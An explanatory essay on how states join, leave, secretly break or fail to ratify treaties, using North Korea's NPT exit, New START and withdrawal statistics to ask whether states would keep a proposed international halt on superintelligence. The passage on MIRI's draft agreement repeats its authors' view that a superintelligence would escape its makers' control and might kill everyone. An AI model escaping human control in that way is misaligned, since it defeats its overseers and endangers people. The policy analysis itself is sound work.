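# Treaty withdrawal, secret violation and non-ratification as evidence of whether a state would keep an AI halt

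## How a state becomes bound by a treaty, and three ways it can fail its partners

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, even if it is called a convention, protocol or pact. A state can fail its treaty partners in three ways. It can withdraw under the treaty's own terms, break the treaty secretly while remaining a party, or sign it but never take the further step that would bind it. Governments look at a state's past failures of this kind when judging whether it would keep a new promise.

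One such promise, so far only proposed, is an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Its proponents think a single defector could ruin it for everybody. Each party's reliability therefore matters more than it does in most treaties, and that of the United States and China matters most. But judging a state's record requires knowing what it had promised at the time, which depends on what stage the treaty had reached.

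### From a text to an obligation

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules for joining and leaving treaties. Negotiators first adopt a text. In a small negotiation, every participating state must agree to it. At an international conference, a two-thirds vote is enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. Adoption does not commit any state to the treaty's substance.

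States then sign the treaty. They can agree that signature alone will bind them, but on important matters they usually sign subject to ratification, which gives a legislature or cabinet at home time to review the text. Even before ratification, Article 18 bars a signatory from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

Ratification is the formal act by which a state tells the other states that it consents to be bound by a treaty. Its government gives a document either to those states or to a depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate gives its advice and consent, though people often speak of the Senate ratifying it. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

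A state that ratifies a treaty may not be bound immediately, because the treaty must first enter into force. It does so on the date or condition set in its text or, if the text sets neither, once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. Nigeria, for example, ratified the Vienna Convention in July 1969, according to the list of parties in the Dutch government's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties*, but the Convention bound no state until January 1980. Once a treaty is in force, each party must perform it in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law to excuse a failure to do so.

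China, one of the two states that matter most for an AI halt, acceded to the Convention in September 1997. The other, the United States, signed in April 1970, and President Nixon urged the Senate to consent in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Dutch government's list still shows no American ratification. The missing ratification matters less because the State Department, in a statement quoted in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), regards many of the Convention's provisions as customary law, which binds states through settled practice whether or not they have joined a treaty. There is still room to argue over which provisions "many" covers.

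### How obligations end

Under Article 54, a party may withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the departing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

The drafters of Article 56 could not agree on which treaties by their nature allow withdrawal. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer recounts in *Terminating Treaties* that Sir Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a report for the UN's International Law Commission, wanted disarmament treaties without an exit clause to run indefinitely, but would have let states leave trade treaties and alliances. His list divided the commission, and the final wording relies on what the parties intended. An AI halt without an exit clause would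 raise the same dispute. Helfer also calls it an open question whether these default rules on exit have become customary law, which matters if the United States is a party, because it has not ratified the Vienna Convention.

A state that tries to leave a treaty by an invalid route remains a party, and if it stops performing, it may well be in breach. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN's Human Rights Committee and its Secretary-General both rejected the attempt, and in 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the covenant as if it had never left.

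A valid exit also takes time. Under Article 70, a departing state must meet all its treaty obligations until its withdrawal takes effect, most often six or twelve months after it gives notice, and it remains responsible for whatever it did before then. Helfer sees this as a deterrent because it stops a state from leaving and breaking the rule on the same day.

Article 60 lets a state's partners suspend or end a treaty after a material breach, which means either a repudiation with no legal ground or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If there are only two parties, the injured one can act alone. In a larger treaty, the other parties must normally agree unanimously to end it, but any one of them may suspend its own performance if the treaty is one where a breach by one party radically changes the position of all the others. A halt on superintelligence would probably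 fit this description as well as any treaty could.

The last way a state can leave a treaty is to argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. A state cannot use this argument if its own breach caused the change. Changed circumstances would probably be a weak ground for quitting an AI halt, because everyone who negotiates one will expect the technology to change.

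### The three failures

Two questions separate the three failures: is the state bound, and is its conduct open?

A state that lawfully withdraws from a treaty does so openly and remains bound until the notice period ends. It is like a tenant who gives the two months' notice required by the lease, pays rent until the end and moves out. The landlord may be annoyed and lose money, but he has no legal grounds for complaint.

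A state commits a covert violation when it secretly breaks a treaty that binds it. It is like a tenant who stays in the flat and pays the rent on time but secretly sublets the spare room, which the lease forbids. The tenant can keep doing this only while the landlord believes that the lease is being followed.

A state that fails to ratify a treaty acts openly, as a state that withdraws does, but it never becomes bound. It is like a couple who view a flat, agree the rent and initial the terms, subject to speaking to their bank, and then never speak to the bank. They have broken no lease, because there is none, though the landlord may have turned other people away in the meantime.

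Of the three, only covert violation is illegal, but legality is a poor guide to how much harm each one does. The harm depends on what the agreement was for and how quickly the other side can adjust. A tenant's departure, for example, hardly affects a landlord with a queue of applicants but may bankrupt one who has just borrowed against the rent. To assess the harm in the case of an AI halt, we therefore need to look at what the halt would require of its parties.

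### What an AI halt would require

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, which published it in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop AI development that leads towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using the AI they already have.

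The draft limits the amount of computation used to train an AI. Its drafters would have preferred to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can say with confidence what a new system will be capable of before its developers train it. The draft measures the size of a training run by its total number of FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft prohibits training.
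- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computation beforehand, and inspectors from both the United States and China, standing in the building, must approve the run in writing.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without asking.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The draft would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, because training it took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the articles, cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025.

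A cap on computation is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the computers are, so each party would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and bring it into declared, monitored facilities. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. The threshold of sixteen is based on the training limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s running well need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a cluster small enough to escape monitoring could reach the prohibited level only very slowly.

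The draft also restricts research, which is the part its drafters seem least happy about. Better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability roughly threefold each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and would fall below the level at which anyone has to ask permission.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. Each member would have a veto over the technical body that does the daily work. Other states would join the agreement, and some might later join the council. The draft also provides for short-notice inspections and allows withdrawal on twelve months' notice.

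One defector could be enough to undo an AI halt. Scher and colleagues compare their draft with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has lasted even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. The world can live, if uneasily, with nine nuclear states. But Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would escape its makers' control and plausibly kill everyone, whichever country built it. Even if the defector managed to control it, that state might gain economic and military power that no other state could match, and its former partners would still have lost. Neither argument will persuade someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or very far off.

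The same reasoning leads them to want every country to join. They guess that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries halted with no enforcement elsewhere, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They made these rough estimates in 2025, and they say they do not know how far frontier AI was from superintelligence at the time.

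They acknowledged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to stop. The conference version of the draft (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) still said in July 2026 that the political will did not exist. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after a crisis or a near miss, and proposes starting with smaller steps such as sharing information about chips. That hope is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect a halt in any particular year.

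Other people do not want a halt. Some consider it unnecessary and would instead license AI developers, build defences early, or replace the race with one joint international project. Others expect a short pause to be enough, because AI systems could themselves take over research on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, or too untrustworthy for anyone to rely on their solution.

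Others think a halt would do harm. Governments could turn the tools for tracking chips and researchers against their own citizens, and a halt would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and give up the American lead. The authors accept that these costs are real but think the present course is worse, since it could leave the most powerful technology ever built in the hands of perhaps ten people or fewer. Much of this dispute depends on how hard alignment is, and nobody has a good way of measuring that.

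We can ask about reliability without settling the dispute, because any government considering a halt would have to ask whether its partners would keep to it. Suppose Washington and Beijing had negotiated a text along these lines. Either could announce a year later that it was leaving, then build what it liked once the notice period ended. Either could stay in and secretly train a forbidden model. Or one could sign but never ratify, so that the other had to choose between stopping alone and not stopping. Which of these should a partner fear most?

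## Sorting a case: withdrawal, violation, non-ratification or something else

Politicians say the other side "tore up" the treaty in almost every case of failure, whether that state gave six months' notice of withdrawal or cheated for ten years. A government using another state's record to judge whether it would keep an AI halt can separate most cases by asking five questions in order.

1. Was a binding commitment in force for that state at the time? If the state had only signed, the case is one of non-ratification. If the treaty had expired, or the deal was political rather than legal (Washington's view of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal), there was no treaty obligation to break.
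2. Did the state announce that it was stopping? If it carried on in public as a loyal party while doing the forbidden thing in private, the case is a covert violation.
3. Did the treaty permit the state to stop, and did the state serve the required notice? If so, it withdrew lawfully. If not, it either bungled its exit or broke the treaty openly.
4. Had forbidden conduct begun before the notice took effect? If so, the notice does not erase it: a state that cheats in March and gives notice in June has two entries on its record.
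5. Is the violation established, or does only a rival allege it? A finding by inspectors or an admission is good evidence. An accusation from a competitor is weaker, and competitors often accuse each other at once, as Washington and Moscow did over the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Until better evidence turns up, the entry should read "alleged", with the accuser's name.

The first step in sorting a case is to check whether the state had promised to refrain from the conduct in question. India and North Korea both tested nuclear weapons, but only North Korea had ever promised not to build them, as du Preez and Potter (2003) point out in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. India's tests are therefore evidence of what India wanted, but not of whether it keeps its promises.

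### Why leaving differs from cheating

Scholars have blurred these categories too. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, blames a habit of modelling treaties as a Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In that model, anything other than cooperation counts as defection. Helfer quotes one legal scholar, John Setear, who classed failures to negotiate, sign, ratify and comply all as defection.

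Helfer wants to add exit as a third move, alongside cooperating and defecting. He cites an experiment by the political scientist John Orbell and colleagues, who let players in such a game take a fixed payment and leave. More defectors than cooperators left, although the experimenters had expected the reverse because cooperators earn less. They attributed the result to a sense of duty among the cooperators. A laboratory game is weak evidence about governments, but the experimenters could see this difference only because they treated leaving and cheating as separate choices.

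Helfer then compares exit and breach in four respects, beginning with membership and voice. A state that breaks a treaty remains a member, so it can still send delegates to meetings, use the treaty's procedures for settling disputes and put its nationals on the monitoring bodies. A state that exits loses all of this. A state that signs but never ratifies is somewhere in between. The United States, for example, attends meetings of the Convention on Biological Diversity as an observer. Continued membership is a problem when a state is cheating. Under MIRI's draft AI halt, a superpower that cheated would keep its veto over the technical body responsible for detecting violations.

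Injured partners may also respond in kind to a breach but not to a lawful exit, and a partner that imposed the treaty's penalties on a departing state might itself be in breach. Helfer adds that governments have a selfish reason not to penalize a departing state, since they may later want to use the exit clause themselves.

The remaining parties can shut a departing state out of some treaties' benefits, such as the low tariffs under a trade agreement. But a state that leaves a treaty on the ozone layer still benefits from the ozone layer that the others protect. Likewise, a state that left an AI halt would still benefit from the others' restraint.

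Governments can also punish a state outside the treaty, for example by restricting trade or cutting aid, even if it left lawfully. Helfer doubts that they often will, because each would rather someone else took on the burden. He gives the example of the whaling convention, which states left or threatened to leave on more than a dozen occasions. American law allowed trade sanctions even against countries outside the convention, yet studies available in 2005 found that the United States had never sanctioned a whaling state for ignoring its rules. It had too much other business with Japan and Russia to impose sanctions.

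Reputation is the hardest of the four to assess. Helfer expects little damage when a state that could have cheated quietly instead gives notice and explains itself, because it has shown some respect for the rules. But he says a state that repeatedly leaves treaties or refuses to ratify them may end up looking as unreliable as one that violates them, and he thought the United States was heading that way. Following the proper procedure also does little for a state's reputation if it leaves after its partners have delivered their side of the bargain but before delivering its own.

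Helfer concedes that when the stakes are very high, a lawful exit is unlikely to protect a state from punishment outside the treaty. He quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, who said that leaving the nuclear treaty "does not get them off the hook of the Security Council". If that is right, one of the four differences, exposure to outside punishment, disappears in the cases that matter most for an AI halt, and the reputational difference shrinks if the departing state had been cheating beforehand. The differences in voice and treaty sanctions remain, but neither would reassure a partner that has just watched a rival leave. The public notice would help, because the partner would learn what is happening and have time to react.

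Helfer's main example of a high-stakes exit is North Korea. Its history supports him less neatly than the quotation suggests.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), every party except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections. North Korea joined in December 1985. The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010) attributes this to Moscow, which apparently would not otherwise supply two reactors. North Korea then took more than six years to bring its inspection agreement into force.

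According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992, and the agency's first inspections soon showed that the declared plutonium did not match the waste, which suggested that North Korea had made plutonium it had not declared. Inspectors asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency demanded a "special inspection", a power it had never used. North Korea responded on 12 March by giving notice that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the agency's board found it in non-compliance with its inspection agreement.

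The supreme-interests clause in Article X of the NPT lets a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council, and must state what the events were. It judges for itself whether they were serious enough. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, thinks customary law may require it to judge in good faith, but the treaty doesn't assign anyone to check.

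In June 1993, with one day of the notice period left, North Korea "suspended" its withdrawal and began talking to the United States. The talks produced the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. IAEA inspectors confirmed that the freeze held for about eight years.

In October 2002, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a programme for enriching uranium, which is another route to a bomb. North Korea later denied the admission. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel deliveries, and North Korea announced it was lifting the freeze. On 22 December it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors out. On 10 January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day.

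#### Was the exit valid?

North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of its notice period in 1993 and so had only one day left. The argument is ingenious, but there are two good objections to it.

North Korea paused its notice of withdrawal in 1993 and sought to resume it a decade later. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) notes that the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. The Convention has no rule for pausing a notice and resuming it years later. If North Korea's step in 1993 amounted to revoking the notice, it had no notice left to resume.

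Bunn and Timerbaev, who had helped to negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, raised the other objection, that North Korea was combining the waiting period from its 1993 notice with the reasons from its 2003 notice. In 1993 North Korea had cited, among other grounds, an American–South Korean military exercise and the alleged bias of the inspectors. In 2003 it complained that President Bush had placed it in his "axis of evil" and was preparing a pre-emptive strike.

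Lawyers disagree about what follows if the notice was defective. Under the general rule about invalid exits, North Korea would still be a party. Kirgis thinks the three months' notice in Article X may be a promise by the departing state rather than a condition of leaving. In that case the exit could take effect at once, and North Korea would owe reparation to any state harmed by the short notice. The exit could also take effect after three months, whatever North Korea intended. Du Preez and Potter reported in April 2003 that most observers expected it to take effect on 10 April, three months after the announcement.

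That gives three possible answers: 11 January, 10 April and never. The April date seems the fairest, since it gives the other parties the warning they were owed without binding a state to a treaty forever because of a paperwork error. But no authority has settled the matter, and neither the treaty's parties, its depositaries nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement. At the 2005 review conference the chair kept North Korea's nameplate to one side, and in 2010 UN documents still listed the country as a party whose status was "uncertain".

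The International Peace Institute explains why nobody wanted to decide whether North Korea had left the treaty. If North Korea ever came back, it would be convenient to have no official withdrawal as a precedent. Accepting the exit and doing nothing would suggest that a state may prepare a weapons programme inside the treaty and then leave, but punishing the exit would mean punishing a state for using a right the treaty gave it. Any acceptance would also create a new kind of country, one that had joined the treaty without nuclear weapons and left to get them.

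#### What the Security Council punished

North Korea's exit from the NPT in 2003 went unpunished despite the high stakes. China and Russia opposed Security Council action, and on 9 April the Council's president told reporters only that members had "expressed their concern". Ten years earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal*, Chinese opposition had similarly reduced a demand that North Korea stay in the treaty to a request that it admit inspectors.

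In its withdrawal letter, North Korea said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons. In February 2005 it announced that it had them, and in October 2006 it tested one. The Security Council passed Resolution 1718 only after the test, imposing sanctions and demanding that North Korea return to the NPT. After a second test in 2009, the Council imposed further sanctions in Resolution 1874. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it respond to threats to peace whether or not anyone has broken a treaty, so it never had to decide whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT.

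Helfer's concession therefore needs a qualification. North Korea's lawful or nearly lawful exit did not protect it from sanctions, but the exit alone did not bring them either. The sanctions came more than three years later, after North Korea had tested a bomb. They also failed to make it disarm. North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests and probably has dozens of warheads, and in May 2026 its UN envoy repeated that it was not bound by the non-proliferation treaty, according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). If states waited for the equivalent of a first nuclear test before punishing withdrawal from an AI halt, a superintelligence might already exist.

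#### How to file it

North Korea was bound by the treaty and announced that it was withdrawing. The treaty allowed withdrawal after a notice period, which North Korea arguably never completed. How the case is classified depends on what North Korea did before it gave notice.

The evidence for that conduct varies in strength. Inspectors found the plutonium discrepancy through their own analysis, and the agency's board, not a rival government, ruled on it. That establishes that North Korea breached the inspection agreement, but not that it had built a weapon. Du Preez and Potter wrote in 2003 that many people believed it had enough plutonium for one or two weapons, but that no public proof existed. The uranium allegation rested at first on American intelligence and a disputed conversation. By 2010 North Korea had itself said that it was developing an enrichment programme, which made the allegation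 much stronger.

North Korea first violated the treaty covertly, then breached it openly by cutting the seals, and finally withdrew with defective notice. By January 2003 it already had the reactor, the spent fuel, the reprocessing plant and trained scientists, and had probably separated some plutonium. Withdrawal gave it a legal argument for what it was going to do next, so classifying the whole case as "withdrawal" would wrongly suggest that the exit clause let it get the bomb.

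### Cases that fit none of the three

North Korea's treatment of the seals was an open breach, which is a separate category. It told the agency that it was lifting the freeze, then removed the equipment while inspectors were still in the country. A state that does this is still bound by the treaty but does not hide its violation. Helfer calls such breaches "noisy" and thinks states sometimes use them to force a renegotiation. He expects them to damage the state more than an exit would, because they entitle the injured partners to stop complying too. For a partner, an open breach is easier to deal with than a secret one, though it comes without a notice period.

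Some withdrawals fail for technical legal reasons. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965 although the UN Charter has no exit clause. It returned within a few years, and everybody agreed to treat its absence as a pause in participation. In March 2005, the United States withdrew from an optional protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about consular rights. That protocol also has no exit clause, and Helfer notes that the United States apparently meant its withdrawal to take effect immediately, without the Vienna Convention's default twelve months' notice, which may not bind it.

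The American exit was a withdrawal of doubtful validity, with no covert violation of the treaty the United States left. It somewhat resembles North Korea's, since both states cut the notice short, and the United States also admitted that it had earlier failed to give foreigners on death row their consular rights. But those rights come from a separate convention, which it did not leave, and it promised to comply with the court's existing judgments. It had not used the protocol to hide preparations for something the protocol forbade.

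#### Russia suspends New START

New START was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian strategic nuclear arsenals. The two countries signed it in 2010 and extended it in 2021. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for on-site inspections, according to the VietNamNet news report *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*.

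In February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Russia would not allow inspections or exchange data, but it said it would stay within the numerical limits. Russia did not use the treaty's withdrawal clause, which required three months' notice, and the treaty had no clause for suspension. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data in response.

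Russia accused the United States of breaking New START first. This was its one possible legal defence, because a material breach would have entitled Russia to suspend the treaty. No neutral body existed to rule on the accusation. But Putin's main grievance was American support for Ukraine, which New START did not regulate, and inspections were central to the treaty. "Open breach" is therefore the better label, with a note that Russia disputes it. The case also shows that a state can end inspections and data exchanges while still claiming to comply. The United States then had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence to check Russia's promise to respect the treaty's limits.

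#### New START expires

New START ended on 5 February 2026, the date set by its own terms. Neither side withdrew, and neither broke a promise by letting it lapse. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but the United States did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own, and it wanted China in any new agreement.

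It is less clear what replaced the treaty. Two days after it expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By October, Kommersant was reporting that the United States and Russia had no treaty, no tacit arrangement and no negotiations. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but this agreement does not limit anyone's warheads.

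A treaty's expiry should not be counted as a broken promise. Like a refusal to ratify, it may still be informative, because it shows what a government was unwilling to keep promising. Here that evidence counts more against the United States than against Russia, since Russia offered to keep the limits. But the offer required little of Russia if it had no plans to exceed them soon.

| Case | Sorted as | Why |
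|---|---|---|
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium, found in 1992 | Covert violation | Inspectors found the mismatch and the IAEA board ruled on it |
| North Korea cuts the seals, 2002 | Open breach | It was still bound and acted in plain view |
| North Korea leaves the NPT, 2003 | Withdrawal with defective notice, after a violation | The treaty allowed exit, but North Korea relied on a ten-year-old notice |
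| United States leaves the consular protocol, 2005 | Withdrawal of doubtful validity | The protocol has no exit clause, and Washington gave no notice period |
| Russia suspends New START, 2023 | Open breach, disputed by Russia | The treaty had an exit clause, which Russia did not use, and no suspension clause |
| New START ends, 2026 | Expiry | The obligation ran out on its agreed date |

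## What a record of withdrawals shows

Withdrawals are easier to count than secret violations or failures to ratify, because a state that leaves a treaty lawfully must give notice. It is harder to tell which withdrawals help predict whether the state will keep its next promise.

### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a multilateral treaty about once every ten days. But the exits were concentrated in a few treaties that turned out badly for many of their members. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost even one member.

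The 3.5% figure understates the long-term risk of withdrawal, because many of these treaties were recent when Helfer counted. Of the 265 concluded between 1945 and 1949, 37 (14%) had lost at least one member. An AI halt might have to last for decades, so these older treaties are the better comparison.

Helfer also left out bilateral treaties, partly because the UN's records of them are less complete and partly because one party's exit ends the treaty. His figures therefore exclude the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defences. An AI halt that depended on the United States and China would be more like that treaty than like the average convention on trade or labour.

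Most exits are also routine. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Schmidt examined 1,430 withdrawals in the UN's records from 1945 to 2010 and classed only 572 as unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while others stay bound. In the other 60%, states had ended a treaty together, as the members of the Warsaw Pact did in 1991, or had replaced it with a newer one. For example, a state that ratifies the International Labour Organization's convention on the minimum working age automatically leaves up to nine older conventions, so tightening its rules on child labour can add several withdrawals to its record.

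Even the 572 include some withdrawals from obsolete treaties, where nobody was relying on the state to stay. Helfer gives the example of Australia, whose foreign ministry proposed in 2003 to leave three labour conventions because they no longer served any purpose.

A raw count of withdrawals is a poor measure of a state's reliability. Bang-Jensen, in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, found more than 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. Even after allowing for how many treaties each state had joined, the states most prone to leave included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. These are among the countries most invested in international cooperation, and few governments would trust North Korea over Sweden because North Korea has left fewer treaties.

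Bang-Jensen explains part of the pattern by separating two motives. In a "principled" exit, a state leaves because it disagrees with the treaty's rules. Early labour conventions, for example, barred women from certain work in the name of protecting them, and countries with stronger rights for women and workers were more likely to leave. In a "pragmatic" exit, a state leaves to avoid consequences for something it is doing or expects to do. Her example is Burundi's departure from the International Criminal Court. An exit like Burundi's should worry treaty partners far more than one over an outdated labour rule.

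The exits worth counting are those from treaties that were still in use and placed some burden on the state, where the state did not take on a similar promise elsewhere. This excludes most of the 1,547 exits. Applying the filter requires reading the cases, since Helfer notes that the databases rarely record why a state left.

### What exit does to a state's relations

If leaving a treaty marks a state as unreliable, other governments should treat it differently afterwards. Schmidt tested whether they do, and which governments do.

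A treaty exit is public, so on the usual theory of reputation every government should become warier of the state that left, including governments outside the treaty. Schmidt thinks governments learn mainly from their own experience, so the remaining members, who were let down and harmed by the exit, should become warier than outsiders, who lost nothing. A third theory is that exit has no effect of its own, because relations had already worsened and that led to the exit.

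Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many of the departing state's existing treaties each other state ratified each year. In 1975, for instance, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's score towards the United States was four. His data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties and 74,255 ratifications. He studied only the first exit from each treaty, because one exit often prompts others, which left 222 cases.

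Schmidt then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change. His illustration has seven imaginary states, one of which leaves a treaty that two of the others belong to. Before the exit, those two members each join the departing state in an average of 1.5 treaties, and afterwards in 0.5, a fall of 1. The average for the four outsiders falls from 1 to 0.5, a fall of 0.5. Because the outsiders' average also fell, something besides the exit was evidently reducing everybody's treaty-making, so he attributes only the difference between the two falls, 0.5, to the exit.

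The actual analysis works the same way, but with closer comparisons. Schmidt matched each treaty member with up to five states outside the treaty that resembled it in trade, power, level of democracy and past treaty-making with the departing state.

Over the seven years starting with the exit, the remaining members' ratifications with the departing state fell by 7.9% relative to those of outsiders. The drop was 5.3% one year after the exit and peaked at 9.8% after four years. For a typical treaty with 25 members, Schmidt would have expected about 368 ratifications over the seven years without the exit, and about 29 fewer with it.

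The outsiders' own behaviour did not change significantly, which counts against the theory that everyone reacts alike. Schmidt also reran the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier. If relations had already been worsening before the exits, this test should also have found a fall, but it did not.

These detailed figures come from the working paper. In his summary of the published article for the *American Journal of Political Science*, Schmidt puts the fall at 7–8% and again reports no significant effect among non-members.

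Withdrawals sometimes reduced cooperation on other subjects too. After a state left a security or economic treaty, the remaining members also ratified fewer human rights and environmental treaties with it. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had a weaker effect on other subjects and mainly reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment. Schmidt's explanation is that a partner's departure from a trade or security treaty hurts the other members directly, whereas the harm from leaving a fisheries agreement, for example, is slower and falls on everybody. The effect across subjects shrank when he excluded treaties that belonged to both groups.

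The result for security treaties deserves some caution, because only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic treaties. Schmidt therefore added a case study of France's 1966 withdrawal from the agreement that governed the status of NATO forces. NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France for several years afterwards. Japan, which was outside the alliance, kept conspicuously quiet, and the Soviet ambassador offered France a treaty.

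NATO members' cooperation with France had recovered to its earlier level by 1972, soon after de Gaulle's death, perhaps because they blamed him more than the country. France may have been lucky, since a change of leader made little difference across Schmidt's full set of cases.

Schmidt measured how partners behave after an exit, but did not test whether a state that has left one treaty is more likely to leave another. The members could be punishing the state that left, or be angry with it, without having learned anything about its future conduct. If an exit were good evidence about future conduct, we would expect outsiders to use it too.

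Or perhaps the outsiders had little reason to care. A state usually risks little by ratifying one more multilateral treaty alongside a state that might leave. It would lose a great deal if it agreed to halt the development of superintelligence and the other state left, so it would probably study the other state's whole record, including exits from treaties it had never joined itself. Schmidt's result suggests that China would hold the American exit from the ABM Treaty against Washington less than Russia would. I would not expect that difference to persist in a negotiation over an AI halt.

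### The American and Chinese records

The table below omits the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty because the United States justified it by accusing Russia of cheating, and that accusation is more important than the withdrawal itself.

| Exit | Notice | Stated reason | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty | Six months, from December 2001 | The treaty prevented defences against terrorists and hostile states with missiles | The treaty ended; Russia abandoned the START II arms treaty, though the two countries had just signed a looser one |
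| United States, Open Skies Treaty | Six months, from May 2020 | Russia was restricting observation flights | Russia left in 2021; the other members carried on |
| United States, Paris Agreement, first exit | One year, from November 2019 | Unfair economic burden | No other state left; the United States rejoined in February 2021 |
| United States, Paris Agreement, second exit | One year, from January 2025 | Unfair economic burden | The exit took effect in January 2026, and Washington abandoned its emissions pledge |
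| United States, UN climate convention | One year, from February 2026 | The body was contrary to American interests | The exit is due to take effect in February 2027 |
| China, alliance with the Soviet Union | One year, from April 1979, that it would not renew | The world had changed, and the alliance existed only in name | The alliance expired in 1980 |
| China, International Rice Commission | None, though the rules required six months | Not known | Not known |

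The United States has withdrawn from important treaties. The ABM Treaty was the main limit on missile defence for thirty years, and the Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Washington gave the required notice in both cases. The ABM Treaty had the same kind of supreme-interests clause as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Washington did not need Russia to accept its reasons.

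#### The withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Not all of these are treaty withdrawals. The tax research body IBFD explains in *United States Orders Withdrawal from 66 International Entities* that withdrawing from a UN entity means the United States stops taking part or stops paying. The list includes UN Water and the UN Population Fund, neither of which is a treaty. It also includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which mainly supply market data, according to an article in The Nation (2026).

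The United States had already stopped participating in some of the 66 before the order, so Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) says the practical effect is harder to measure than the symbolism.

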